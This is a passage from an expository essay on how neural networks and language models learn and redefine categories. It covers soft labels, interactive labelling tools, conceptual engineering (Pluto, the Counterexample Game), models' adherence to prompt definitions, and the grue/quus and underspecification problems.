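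The hardest examples also include many mistakes. In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues tracked a model's confidence in each training example as it learned. The examples on which its confidence kept changing were the most useful for improving performance on new kinds of data, while those it consistently got wrong were often mislabelled. *When Less Is More* (Max Marion and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that text of middling difficulty was generally better for training language models than the easiest or hardest text.

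In more recent work, the best choice depends on the quality of the data and of the selection, as well as the number of examples. In *Why Less Is More (Sometimes)* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob, Mohammad Pezeshki and Reyhane Askari-Hemmat analyse an imperfect judge that selects examples by their difficulty and correctness. They derive conditions under which training on a small selected set gives better results than training on all the data, and experiments on ImageNet support their predictions.

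Developers who train language models by rewarding correct answers have a related reason to prefer problems of intermediate difficulty. *DAPO* (Qiying Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model can't learn anything from the comparison, so the method skips that problem. The set of useful problems therefore changes as the model improves.

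### Recording how judges split

When judges disagree about an item that a program has selected, the usual practice is to record the majority label. A bookend that 60% of people call furniture then gets the same label as a chair. A soft label instead records the proportion of people who call the bookend furniture, in this case 0.6.

Let q be the recorded share of yes answers and p the network's probability of yes. The cross-entropy loss is:

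−q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

With the majority label, q is 1. The loss is 0.51 if the network answers p = 0.6 and only 0.01 if it answers p = 0.99, so training pushes the network towards certainty. With the soft label, q is 0.6. The loss is 0.67 for p = 0.6 and 1.85 for p = 0.99, so training penalises certainty. The slope of the loss with respect to the network's score is p − q. With a soft label, this slope reaches zero when p matches the split, whereas with a majority label it never quite does. Soft labels therefore directly counteract the excess steepness that studies have found in language models' answers.

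Training on every individual vote has the same effect, because six copies of the bookend marked "yes" and four marked "no" give the same average loss. Training only on the majority label does the damage, because it discards the minority votes.

Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, collected about 50 judgments for each of 10,000 small photographs. Networks trained on the share of judges who chose each label did better on photographs from other collections than networks trained on single labels, and they were harder to fool with small deliberate changes to the images. Fifty judgments per image are expensive, but fewer give only a rough estimate of these shares. If 60% of people would choose a label, the typical error is about 7 percentage points with 50 judges and 22 with five. Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller (2022),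 in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked each judge for probabilities instead of a single label and got comparable results with far fewer people.

A soft label doesn't record whether the judges were unsure, firmly disagreed with one another or misread the question. To find out, a researcher could ask the same people again, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did, or ask them to explain their answers.

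### When the judge's concept changes too

The methods described so far treat the judge's concept as fixed, but people often work out what they mean by a category as they label examples. Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, built a tool called Mocha for this situation. They compare the situation to a discussion about sandwiches, in which someone who defines a sandwich as meat between two slices of bread may revise the definition when asked about grilled cheese.

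Mocha learns readable rules from the user's labels. Suppose a user has labelled the restaurant review "Breakfast was delicious" as about the product, and Mocha has learned that "delicious" or "good" indicates that label. A language model then generates a near miss, such as "Breakfast was good but overpriced", which fits the rule but is probably about price. The user labels the new sentence, and Mocha updates its rules. Mocha shows the changed words in black and the rest in grey, so the user can see what might have changed the label.

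Eighteen people used Mocha to label restaurant reviews or the emotions in passages from stories. The researchers then compared each person's final labels with the answers of a model trained on that person's real examples, with or without the generated ones. They scored the models by F1, which combines two measures:

- precision, the share of items the model puts in a class that really belong there
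- recall, the share of the class's real members that the model finds

The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.99 finds nearly every member but is wrong about two-thirds of the items it accepts. Its F1 is 0.50, well below the ordinary average of precision and recall (0.66), because F1 is high only when both are high.

F1 rose for 16 of the 18 participants when the training data included the generated sentences, and the average rose from 0.52 to 0.72. Most of the gain came from higher precision. For example, one model had learned that words like "sister" indicated fear, and the participant corrected this by labelling sentences that mentioned sisters but expressed other emotions. However, models trained with the generated sentences also had more labelled data, so the comparison shows that the extra labels helped,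 but not that near misses helped more than the same number of ordinary examples would have.

Participants also changed their own concepts. One decided that "service" should include comments about the staff. Another went back to a sentence about service and added the label "product", reasoning that service is what a doctor's office sells. Highlighting the changed words made people significantly faster at labelling a batch of generated sentences, and they said they learned more about the data.

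*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to images. A user begins with a rough concept, such as healthy food. The system suggests kinds of image to include, such as fresh fruit, or exclude, such as fried fast food, and then looks for borderline images, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise. Each batch concerns one source of doubt, such as how much dressing is too much, so the user can concentrate on that question. After the user labels and comments on the images, a language model rewrites the description that the classifier follows.

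Wang and colleagues' system asks a language model to reason about which cases the current description leaves open, rather than simply choosing images to which the classifier gives a probability near one half. They note that such a classifier's confidence about an image may not match how clear people find it.

The evaluation of Agile Deliberation consisted of 18 sessions of an hour and a half each. Nine people each used Agile Deliberation for one concept and a manual method for the other. The concepts were healthy food and "paid to play", which covers images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. In the manual sessions, participants searched for difficult images and edited the description themselves. At the end of each session, the participant labelled 200 test images. The table gives the average F1 of three classifiers against those labels.

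| Concept and method | Initial description only | Automated decomposition | After the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Wang and colleagues report that Agile Deliberation scored on average 7.5 percentage points higher than automated decomposition, in which a language model expands the description without asking the user anything. They also report an advantage of more than 3 points over manual deliberation. This second comparison uses each group's improvement over its initial description, because the two groups consisted of different people for each concept. For "paid to play", Agile Deliberation gained 11 points and the manual method gained 8. For "healthy food", Agile Deliberation gained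 10 points and the manual method lost 3, but the manual group started at 0.82 and had much less room to improve.

Agile Deliberation's advantage over manual work was also less consistent when the researchers gave the finished descriptions to two other models. For "paid to play", the manual descriptions improved F1 by 15 and 12 points, while those from Agile Deliberation improved it by only 6 and 10. For "healthy food", Agile Deliberation was still ahead.

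All nine participants preferred Agile Deliberation, and they reported needing less effort to get good results with it. People working manually tried about seven searches on average and often returned to the same kind of doubtful case. One said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions". The study did not test the borderline images separately from the automatic rewriting, so either could account for most of the benefit.

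It is also unclear how much the system changed what people meant by a concept. For healthy food, the initial description had a precision of 0.73 against the manual group's labels but only 0.33 against those of the Agile Deliberation group, which accepted far fewer of the images the classifier had called healthy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manual group had an easier concept in mind, but seeing a series of borderline salads may also have made the Agile Deliberation group stricter. If participants had labelled the same test images before and after the session, the researchers could have separated changes in the classifier from changes in the participants' own judgements.

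## Redefining the category

Labelling boundary examples helps a network find the edge of an existing category, but sometimes people want to move the edge. In August 2006, the International Astronomical Union (IAU) was deciding how to define a planet. Under a draft from 16 August, a planet was any body that orbits a star, is neither a star nor a moon, and has enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape. Pluto meets those conditions. The version the astronomers adopted eight days later also required a planet to orbit the Sun and to have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, which Pluto has not done. Nobody had learned anything new about Pluto in those eight days. A network trained on older labels would have called Pluto a planet, and training it on more of them would only have made it more confident.

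### Describing a concept or replacing it

In philosophy, conceptual analysis is the attempt to state the conditions under which people already apply a word. A stipulation instead lays down how to use the word from now on. Conceptual engineering means choosing better concepts and getting people to adopt them. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, divide it into three steps: finding out which concept people currently use, deciding which one would be better, and persuading people to switch. Following the philosopher Sally Haslanger, they call the concept in use the operative concept and the better one the target concept.

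A counterexample from ordinary usage can refute an analysis of a concept, but not a stipulated definition. In 2005, Pluto would have refuted any analysis of "planet" that excluded it, because astronomers and everyone else called it a planet. It doesn't refute the IAU's definition, which changed the category on purpose. A stipulation can still be bad, for example if nobody can tell whether its conditions hold, or if it excludes things it was meant to include. We can check an analysis by comparing it with what people say, but to judge a stipulation we need to know what the category is for.

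### Three ways to change a category

The simplest change is to rewrite the definition, as the IAU did when it added the condition that a planet must have cleared its orbit. This moves the boundary without changing the number of categories.

Another option is to split the category. People who argue about whether a tomato is a fruit usually agree that it is a fruit to a botanist and not to a cook, so using two categories settles the argument. The IAU also split a category in 2006, when it put Pluto in a new class of dwarf planets. Splitting works well when people disagree because they mean different things. It helps much less with vagueness, because the new categories need a boundary between them. Russian has separate words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), and some shades presumably fall between those too.

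Splitting a category in a trained network also requires that the network's features still distinguish the subtypes. Neural collapse can erase those distinctions, so an engineer who expects to split a category later should keep a copy of the network from earlier in training or use features from a layer further from the output.

The remaining option is to add a class for unclear cases. Philosophers object that a middle zone needs exact edges of its own, but this matters less if the edges follow from the consequences of each decision. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and sending an item to a human reviewer has a loss of 0.2. If the probability of "yes" is p, the better of the two definite answers has an expected loss of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so sending the item to a reviewer is better whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

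For an item of furniture whose probability of "yes" follows a logistic curve with its boundary at 5 and a steepness of 1, the unclear class then runs from about 3.6 to 6.4. If a review costs 0.4, the class narrows to between about 4.6 and 5.4. Both sets of edges are exact, but they depend on the cost of a review, so they don't imply that the concept of furniture changes at 3.6.

### The Counterexample Game

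The traditional way to improve a written definition is to look for counterexamples and repair it. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes, and Socrates asks whether one should return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested whether language models can carry on this kind of exchange productively.

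They chose ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "game", "expert", "lie" and "forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short starting definition for each, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One instance of a model read the current definition and described a case that the definition would misclassify. Another instance then revised the definition to handle that case, and the cycle repeated. The second instance had instructions not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

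In the longest runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. There were six chains for each concept, for a total of 6,000 cycles. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged a sample of the counterexamples and definitions. Its accuracy ratings rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and the average conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%.

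The more likely explanation for that last fall is that the models kept producing objections after they had run out of good ones. If the definitions had instead become almost impossible to refute, their accuracy should have kept rising. Only 21% of the sampled counterexamples in these chains were valid, so roughly four repairs in five responded to an objection that the judge rejected.

Drucker and Mahowald also ran shorter chains of ten rounds in which Opus 4.5 played both parts. Overall, 36% of the counterexamples were valid, but the share fell from 69% in the first round to between 17% and 30% from the sixth round on. Letting the model see all the earlier counterexamples and repairs made almost no difference.

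All these figures depend on the judge, so five people (the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy) rated 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus chains. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. A person and Opus disagreed in 108 cases, and in 96 of those Opus accepted the counterexample and the person rejected it. The 9% at the end of the long chains is therefore probably too high.

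The people did not agree very well with one another either. Two raters will agree on many items by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One pair of human raters agreed on 68% of the items, when chance would have given about 54%, so κ was 0.30. Across the ten pairs, κ ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, which statisticians conventionally call slight to fair agreement. κ was 0.42 between Opus and the majority verdict of the human raters. Opus therefore seems to have distinguished better counterexamples from worse ones reasonably well, but with a lower cut-off for accepting them.

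The chain for "game" shows how a low cut-off can make a definition worse. It began with "A game is an activity done for fun." The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. All five people and Opus accepted it, since poker is still a game when a player is miserable. After the repair, a new counterexample described children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it on the grounds that psychologists and ordinary speakers call such play a game. Four of the five people rejected it because they did not think make-believe without rules is a game. By their standards, a model that repairs the definition to include make-believe makes it worse.

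Even valid counterexamples often led to poor repairs. The models tended to add another exception instead of finding a better general condition, although the instructions had warned against lists of exceptions. Such a definition is a bit like an exemplar learner's memory, because it covers the cases already seen but gives little guidance about new ones. Some repairs also undid earlier ones. In the chains that used only Opus, the requirement that an expert must understand principles, not just know things, was added and removed about four times per chain.

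Drucker and Mahowald suggest the models may treat length as a sign of quality. They did not ask people to play the game under the same conditions, so we don't know whether philosophers would do better in 50 quick rounds. Philosophers have improved their analyses over much longer periods, with many people choosing which objections to take seriously. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may find better counterexamples.

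The experiment tested analysis, in which a counterexample is valid if it conflicts with ordinary usage. A person designing a category for a purpose can instead decide whether make-believe should count, as the users of Agile Deliberation did with their borderline images.

### Giving a model someone else's definition

A model that writes definitions badly might still apply them well. *Conceptual engineering using large language models* (Allen, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 on two of the best-known projects in conceptual engineering, the IAU's definition of "planet" and Haslanger's definition of "woman".

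Haslanger's definition of a woman has three parts. People regularly observe or imagine that the person has bodily features associated with a female's role in reproduction. The society's dominant ideology marks people with those features as belonging in subordinate positions. Being seen and marked in this way contributes to the person's actual subordination. Haslanger meant the definition to serve social justice by drawing attention to a pattern of oppression, not to capture ordinary usage.

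Allen gave GPT-4 a definition and a summary of an item's Wikipedia page. The model first wrote an argument about whether the item met the definition and then answered "positive" or "negative". Allen used 100 items per concept from Wikidata, a public database that listed half of them as members. The non-members for "planet" were other objects too small to be stars. For comparison, Allen tested the IAU's draft, definitions from the Oxford English Dictionary, and a definition from Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms. The Homosaurus definition is based on how people identify themselves.

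| Concept | Definition | Disagreements with Wikidata | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | IAU, adopted version | 2 | 0.96 |
| Planet | IAU, draft | 3 | 0.94 |
| Planet | Oxford English Dictionary | 4 | 0.92 |
| Woman | Homosaurus | 2 | 0.96 |
| Woman | Haslanger | 3 | 0.94 |
| Woman | Oxford English Dictionary | 4 | 0.92 |

These scores are high, and Allen judged that Wikidata was wrong in 12 of the 18 disagreements. For example, Wikidata listed a brown dwarf as a planet. But agreement with existing labels is a strange test for a redefinition, because a redefinition should differ from those labels wherever it changes the category.

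The adopted definition of "planet" requires an object to orbit the Sun, so only eight known objects satisfy it. GPT-4 nevertheless accepted 49 of the 50 objects that Wikidata listed as planets. In about 40 cases it must have ignored the words "the Sun" or read them as "a star", which may well be what the astronomers should have written.

Something similar probably happened with "woman". A short Wikipedia summary seldom mentions whether its subject is in a subordinate position, yet GPT-4 classified 48 of the 50 women as women under Haslanger's definition. One of the two exceptions was a politician who had governed an Austrian state. Allen counts this as the model's mistake, and its argument did get the second condition wrong. But the argument also included the correct point that the summary gave no evidence of subordination, which is a good reason not to answer "yes" under this definition.

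Allen considers several objections. GPT-4 sometimes gave false or muddled arguments, so a philosopher using it would have to check them. It is also disputed whether language models understand the words in a definition at all. Allen replies with the philosopher Jennifer Nado's view that conceptual engineering is more about how we sort things than about what our words mean. On that view, a procedure that sorts things usefully is enough. This is a fair reply to the worry about understanding, but it makes checking that the procedure sorts things by the new definition more important.

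The instructions also told the model to answer "negative" if it lacked the information to be sure. Allen suggests allowing a third answer, "undefined", perhaps using a three-valued system called weak Kleene logic. In that system, a statement is undefined if any part of it is. An object that orbits another star would therefore be undefined if nobody knew whether it had cleared its orbit, even though it fails the IAU's first condition. A rule that rejects an object as soon as one condition fails would avoid this.

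A third answer, besides yes and no, for missing information is different from one for borderline cases. With better data we could determine whether a distant object has cleared its orbit, but we might still be unable to decide whether a slightly lumpy one is "nearly round".

### When the new definition conflicts with training

GPT-4's treatment of "the Sun" suggests that a model may fall back on the usual meaning of a word when its prompt gives another. Early tests often found this. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) used Python prompts that swapped the names of two standard functions, one that measures length and one that prints text. Models tended to continue the program as if the names had their usual meanings. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) found that larger models in most families were more likely than smaller ones to finish a familiar phrase from memory when instructed to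 write something else.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested the same weakness more systematically by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One task was adding two-digit numbers in other bases. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 equals 100 instead of 89. When GPT-4 worked step by step, it got 98.2% of sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which programmers use far more often than base 9, so familiarity mattered more than closeness to base 10.

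Another task, from the card game SET, is closer to a redefined category. Three cards form a valid set if, for each attribute such as colour or shape, they are all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues changed the rule for one attribute, the number of symbols, so that exactly two cards had to match. GPT-4's accuracy at finding the missing card fell from 100% to 61%.

GPT-4 could mostly follow the changed rules in simple checks. It gave the next number in base 9 correctly in 90% of cases, and correctly judged whether three given cards were valid under the new SET rule in 96%. It had more trouble using the rules in a longer task. Sixteen worked examples raised its accuracy in base 9 to 88.4%, well short of its 99.9% in base 10.

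Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) found something similar for category labels. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, they gave models definitions written by experts, altered definitions, and definitions swapped between labels. A model that relied on the definitions would change its answers when they were swapped. The models often kept to the meanings they had learned in training, especially on general tasks. Explicit definitions helped more in specialist fields, where the meanings a model has learned are presumably less firmly established.

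The best models of late 2026 have largely overcome this problem when the new meaning is explicit and the question is short. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave three models 1,244 items from *Inverse Scaling* in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of cases and GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in only 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, the two GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinitions had changed their answers.

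Following a new scale of measurement seems to be harder, at least for models that work with images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) changed the scale that eight such models were supposed to use to work out physical quantities. If a model follows the scale fully, its answer should grow tenfold when the scale does. For four of the eight, the answer typically grew only about fivefold (a log-log slope of about 0.7). Every model was most accurate at the usual scale. These results are roughly what we would expect if the answers were a compromise between the number in the prompt and the usual sizes the models have learned.

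### Definitions that the model never sees

A model can't follow a definition that isn't in its input, and it may not detect that one is missing. Wu and Xiao give the example of a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in a particular list. A later clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor has to report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly when given only the later clause, and correctly when also given the definition.

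To study such cases under controlled conditions, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 44% of questions about common words with new meanings, 25% of questions about invented words, and 15% of questions about words in their usual sense. With an invented word, it is at least clear that a definition is needed. The model's errors on redefined common words were also hard to detect, because it often repeated the same wrong answer and its stated confidence identified those errors no better than chance.

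Supplying the original definitions raised the model's accuracy across all the invented vocabularies from 70% to 97%. When the model wrote its own explanation of each term, accuracy rose only to 71%, because the explanations introduced almost as many errors as they fixed. In real contracts, supplying the definition fixed only about half the errors. Some of the rest may not be errors, because a model drafted the answer key. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, they both agreed with the key on only 13.

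These findings matter for companies that remove harmful posts from websites, because their categories change often. A network trained to recognise "hate speech" has a fixed boundary, and moving it requires new labels and retraining. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes an alternative based on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds the relevant passages of a written policy and a language model decides whether a post breaks it. The question changes from whether a post is hate speech to whether it violates this particular policy. The policy has to state exact boundaries and discuss edge cases, because any gap will lead to mistakes.

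*CoPE* (2025) takes a similar approach with a small language model built to read a policy and label posts quickly. A forum for online tutors and a social network can use the same model with different rules.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that adapts by updating a library of earlier cases instead of changing a definition. The two designs resemble the exemplar and definition accounts of human concepts. Changing a written rule can move a whole boundary at once, while adding a case mainly affects similar posts. Cases may be easier to supply than rules when moderators know how they want to treat a post but can't say exactly why.

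All these systems let people redefine a category by editing a document, which takes far less work than retraining. But a system that looks up passages can miss the right one. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, the search returned the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. If the search missed a policy's unusually narrow definition of "threat", the model would probably apply the ordinary meaning without indicating any uncertainty.

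### A new boundary with the old prototype

A new definition may move a concept's boundary without changing people's prototype, their idea of a typical member, even if everyone accepts it. Rudolph and colleagues give the example of rape. Campaigners succeeded in extending the concept to include rape within marriage, but many people may still picture an attack by a stranger in an alley, even though most victims know their attacker.

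This matters for language models because their predictions reflect what is typical as well as what is possible. A model that continues the phrase "Apples are the color" might assign 70% probability to "red", 25% to "green" and 5% to "yellow". Rudolph and colleagues treat such a distribution as a kind of prototype, with weights for each feature instead of a single typical apple. The prototype of a nurse is heavily weighted towards women. A model can classify a male nurse as fully a nurse and still take "she" to refer to the nurse in a story about a nurse and a doctor.

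The definition of "nurse" already includes men, so rewriting it would not help with this. Changing the prototype means changing the model's probabilities, which requires deciding what they should be. About 85% of nurses in the United States were women in 2017. A model that used female pronouns for nurses 95% of the time would overstate that share. Using them 85% of the time would be accurate but might still reinforce a pattern that people want to change. Rudolph and colleagues argue that engineers have to consider values as well as statistics when settling such questions. They also expect that changing what models write will gradually influence how people think, though most of the evidence they cite comes from studies of other media.

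### Changing the feature space

So far, every new category could be described in words the model had already learned. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept that their existing concepts can't express. To learn a concept, he said, we have to test a hypothesis about what it means, and we can only form that hypothesis from concepts we already have.

Clatterbuck and Gentry's *Learning incommensurate concepts* uses simple machine-learning methods to show how such learning might be possible. They distinguish concepts that are regions of a feature space, such as "giraffe" in a space of heights and weights, from concepts that are the dimensions themselves, such as height. Finding a new region is a modest change, but replacing the dimensions is a radical one because it also replaces the learner's whole sense of which things are similar.

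Suppose class A consists of the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, −1), and class B of (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The Bs surround the As, so no straight line separates them. One solution is to keep the space and draw a circle around the As. The other is to define a new dimension:

z = x² + y²

The As have z-values of 0, 1 and 1, and the Bs are all at 9, so a straight line at z = 5 now separates them. The same method works for the rule that two features must match, which has no useful prototype in the original space. If each feature is +1 or −1, their product is +1 when they match and −1 otherwise.

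Clatterbuck and Gentry accept that the circle and the straight line may be mathematically equivalent, since they sort the points in the same way. But the choice between them affects later learning. If z replaces y as the second dimension, the points (0, 3) and (0, −3), which were six units apart, both become (0, 9). A learner who hears a new word applied to one of them will automatically extend it to the other, and can no longer learn a category that includes only one.

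On this account, two systems of concepts are incommensurate when the natural categories of one are not natural categories in the other. A natural category here is one with a simple shape, such as a convex region. Fodor's argument also does not apply to the new dimension, at least in the way Clatterbuck and Gentry intend, because the learning method constructs the dimension from the data, so the learner does not need to have represented it beforehand as a hypothesis.

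Labels play a large part in this process. If we arrange animals by appearance, whales are close to fish and far from horses, so mammals form an awkwardly shaped region. A learner who trusts the label can add a dimension that separates mammals from everything else. Without labels, a learner would tend to find the pattern that explains most of the variation, such as overall size, and might never notice what distinguishes mammals.

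Some evidence suggests that labels have such an effect on people. In a 2007 experiment by Gary Lupyan and colleagues, people learned to approach one kind of alien and flee from another, similar-looking kind. Those who also heard a nonsense name for each kind learned faster and made fewer mistakes, although everyone saw the same pictures. Russian speakers, who have the two words for blue, are faster than English speakers at telling a light blue from a dark one, but slower when both shades are light or both are dark. These results fit the idea that names stretch the space between categories. They don't show that people construct new dimensions as in the mathematical examples, and Clatterbuck and Gentry offer their account only as a way such learning could happen.

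The account does fit what a neural network's earlier layers do in training. The two ReLUs that measured the distance from 20 °C created a new dimension, on which "uncomfortable" became a single range. Redefining a category in a prompt leaves the weights as they were, so the old concept returns as soon as the definition is gone. But retraining a network on new labels can change its features, and other categories that depend on those features may change too. For example, a network that learns to put whales with horses might become worse at predicting which animals live in the sea.

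In all these examples, however, someone else has already decided which animals to call mammals. The learner treats the labels as correct and reshapes its space to fit them, whether they come from a biologist or a careless annotator. Clatterbuck and Gentry also note that many new dimensions could separate the same labelled groups. For the points above, |x| + |y| separates them as well as x² + y² does. It gives the As values of 0 or 1 and the Bs a value of 3, so the boundary falls at 2. This boundary puts a new item at (1.5, 1.5) in class B, whereas the boundary at z = 5 puts it in class A.

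## What examples alone cannot settle

The dimensions x² + y² and |x| + |y| separate the same seven labelled points but put a new item at (1.5, 1.5) in different classes. Labelling that item would rule out one of them, but other dimensions would still fit all eight points and disagree about a ninth. Whether this matters depends on which alternatives we need to take seriously.

### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined someone who has examined many emeralds and found them all green. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for an emerald first examined after t.

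The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t and green otherwise) would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a time. Goodman favored "green" because it is better entrenched, since people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose their concepts but doesn't prove that they choose correctly.

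A preference for convex regions leads a learner to choose green over grue only if its feature space already suits green. If the dimensions are colour and time, green things form one convex region, while grue things form two, a green one before t and a blue one after it. If the dimensions are time and grue-versus-bleen, grue things form one region and green things are split in two at t.

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke gave an arithmetic version of this problem. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defined "quus" so that x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits both addition and quus. A sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant addition by "plus", and not quus, so that your answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5.

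According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic accepts your memory and lets you survey every fact about your mind and past behaviour, then asks which of them determines that you meant addition. You could mention a rule you learned, such as counting two piles together, but she can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. You could say that you are disposed to answer 125, but some numbers are too long for anyone to add, so she can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. Knowing how you are disposed to answer also doesn't establish how you ought to answer.

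Kripke called the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild" and rejected the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words. Philosophers still disagree about how to avoid that conclusion. The difficulty applies equally to people and machines, because, as the philosopher Paul Boghossian observed, the argument would work against anything that has meaning or content.

We can run a network to find out what it answers to 68 + 57, but the answer doesn't tell us whether it has added wrongly or correctly computed some other function. For example, the GPT-2 model trained on an addition table with a square missing learned a function that often differed from addition inside the square. That function fitted the training sums as well as addition did. We call the differing answers errors because we know that the researchers wanted addition.

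### Networks that do equally well on the same test

The same gap exists in ordinary machine learning. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that even the best possible predictor is defined only for inputs that can occur in the data. Two functions can both match that predictor on those inputs and still disagree on all others.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people whom one infected person infects per day at the start, and D the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate:

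β − 1/D

The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so early case counts fit both pairs equally well. At the peak, however, about 30% of the population would be infected at once with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. A doctor could determine which pair is right by measuring how long patients stay infectious, but not by counting the early cases more carefully.

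D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network with much more pretraining. They tested all the copies on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a collection of images that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Network and test images | Average accuracy | Images on which two copies disagree |
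|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% |

Some of the extra disagreement on ObjectNet arises because its images are hard to classify, and two networks that are both wrong can easily give different wrong answers. The results on heavily pixelated photographs are stronger evidence. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies typically varied by 2.4 percentage points on these, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on pixelated ones.

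Language models varied in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions had nearly the same accuracy, but the correlation between their judgments about professions and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

A network can also fail because its training data are misleading. In one skin-cancer dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious spots, so even the most accurate predictor for that dataset would use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues point out that identically trained networks should share the fault in such cases, whereas underspecification gives them different faults. Comparing several such networks can therefore help an engineer decide whether to remove something from the data or add something that is missing.

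The usual reply to grue, quus and underspecification is that no learner considers every possible concept. Gradient descent, the network's design and any earlier training all favour some boundaries over others. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) rely on such limits in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, where one language model has to work out another's concept from labelled texts. They assume that both models consider a limited range of concepts and that any wrong concept sometimes gives a different label from the right one.

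Under those assumptions, a few examples can be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate concepts and each of the 999 wrong ones agrees with the right one on 80% of items. After n random examples, the expected number of wrong candidates that still fit is 999 × 0.8ⁿ, which is about 1.2 after 30 examples and 0.01 after 50. But no number of examples will rule out a wrong candidate that agrees with the right one on every item the learner will see before it has to act, as grue agrees with green on every item observed before t.

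The learner must then rely on a built-in preference to settle what examples can't, and the preference helps only if it suits the category. A preference for labels that seldom change between similar inputs helps a learner recognise apples but misleads it about parity. The copies of ResNet-50 also show that networks with the same design and training method can still disagree considerably. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour an application needs and building in knowledge from outside the dataset. They think this need not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data.

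People depend on built-in preferences too. They may agree more easily on "green" because they have similar eyes and needs and a common language. A network trained on human text may pick up some of the same preferences. But a shared preference makes agreement likely whether or not the preference is correct.

### When familiar features come apart

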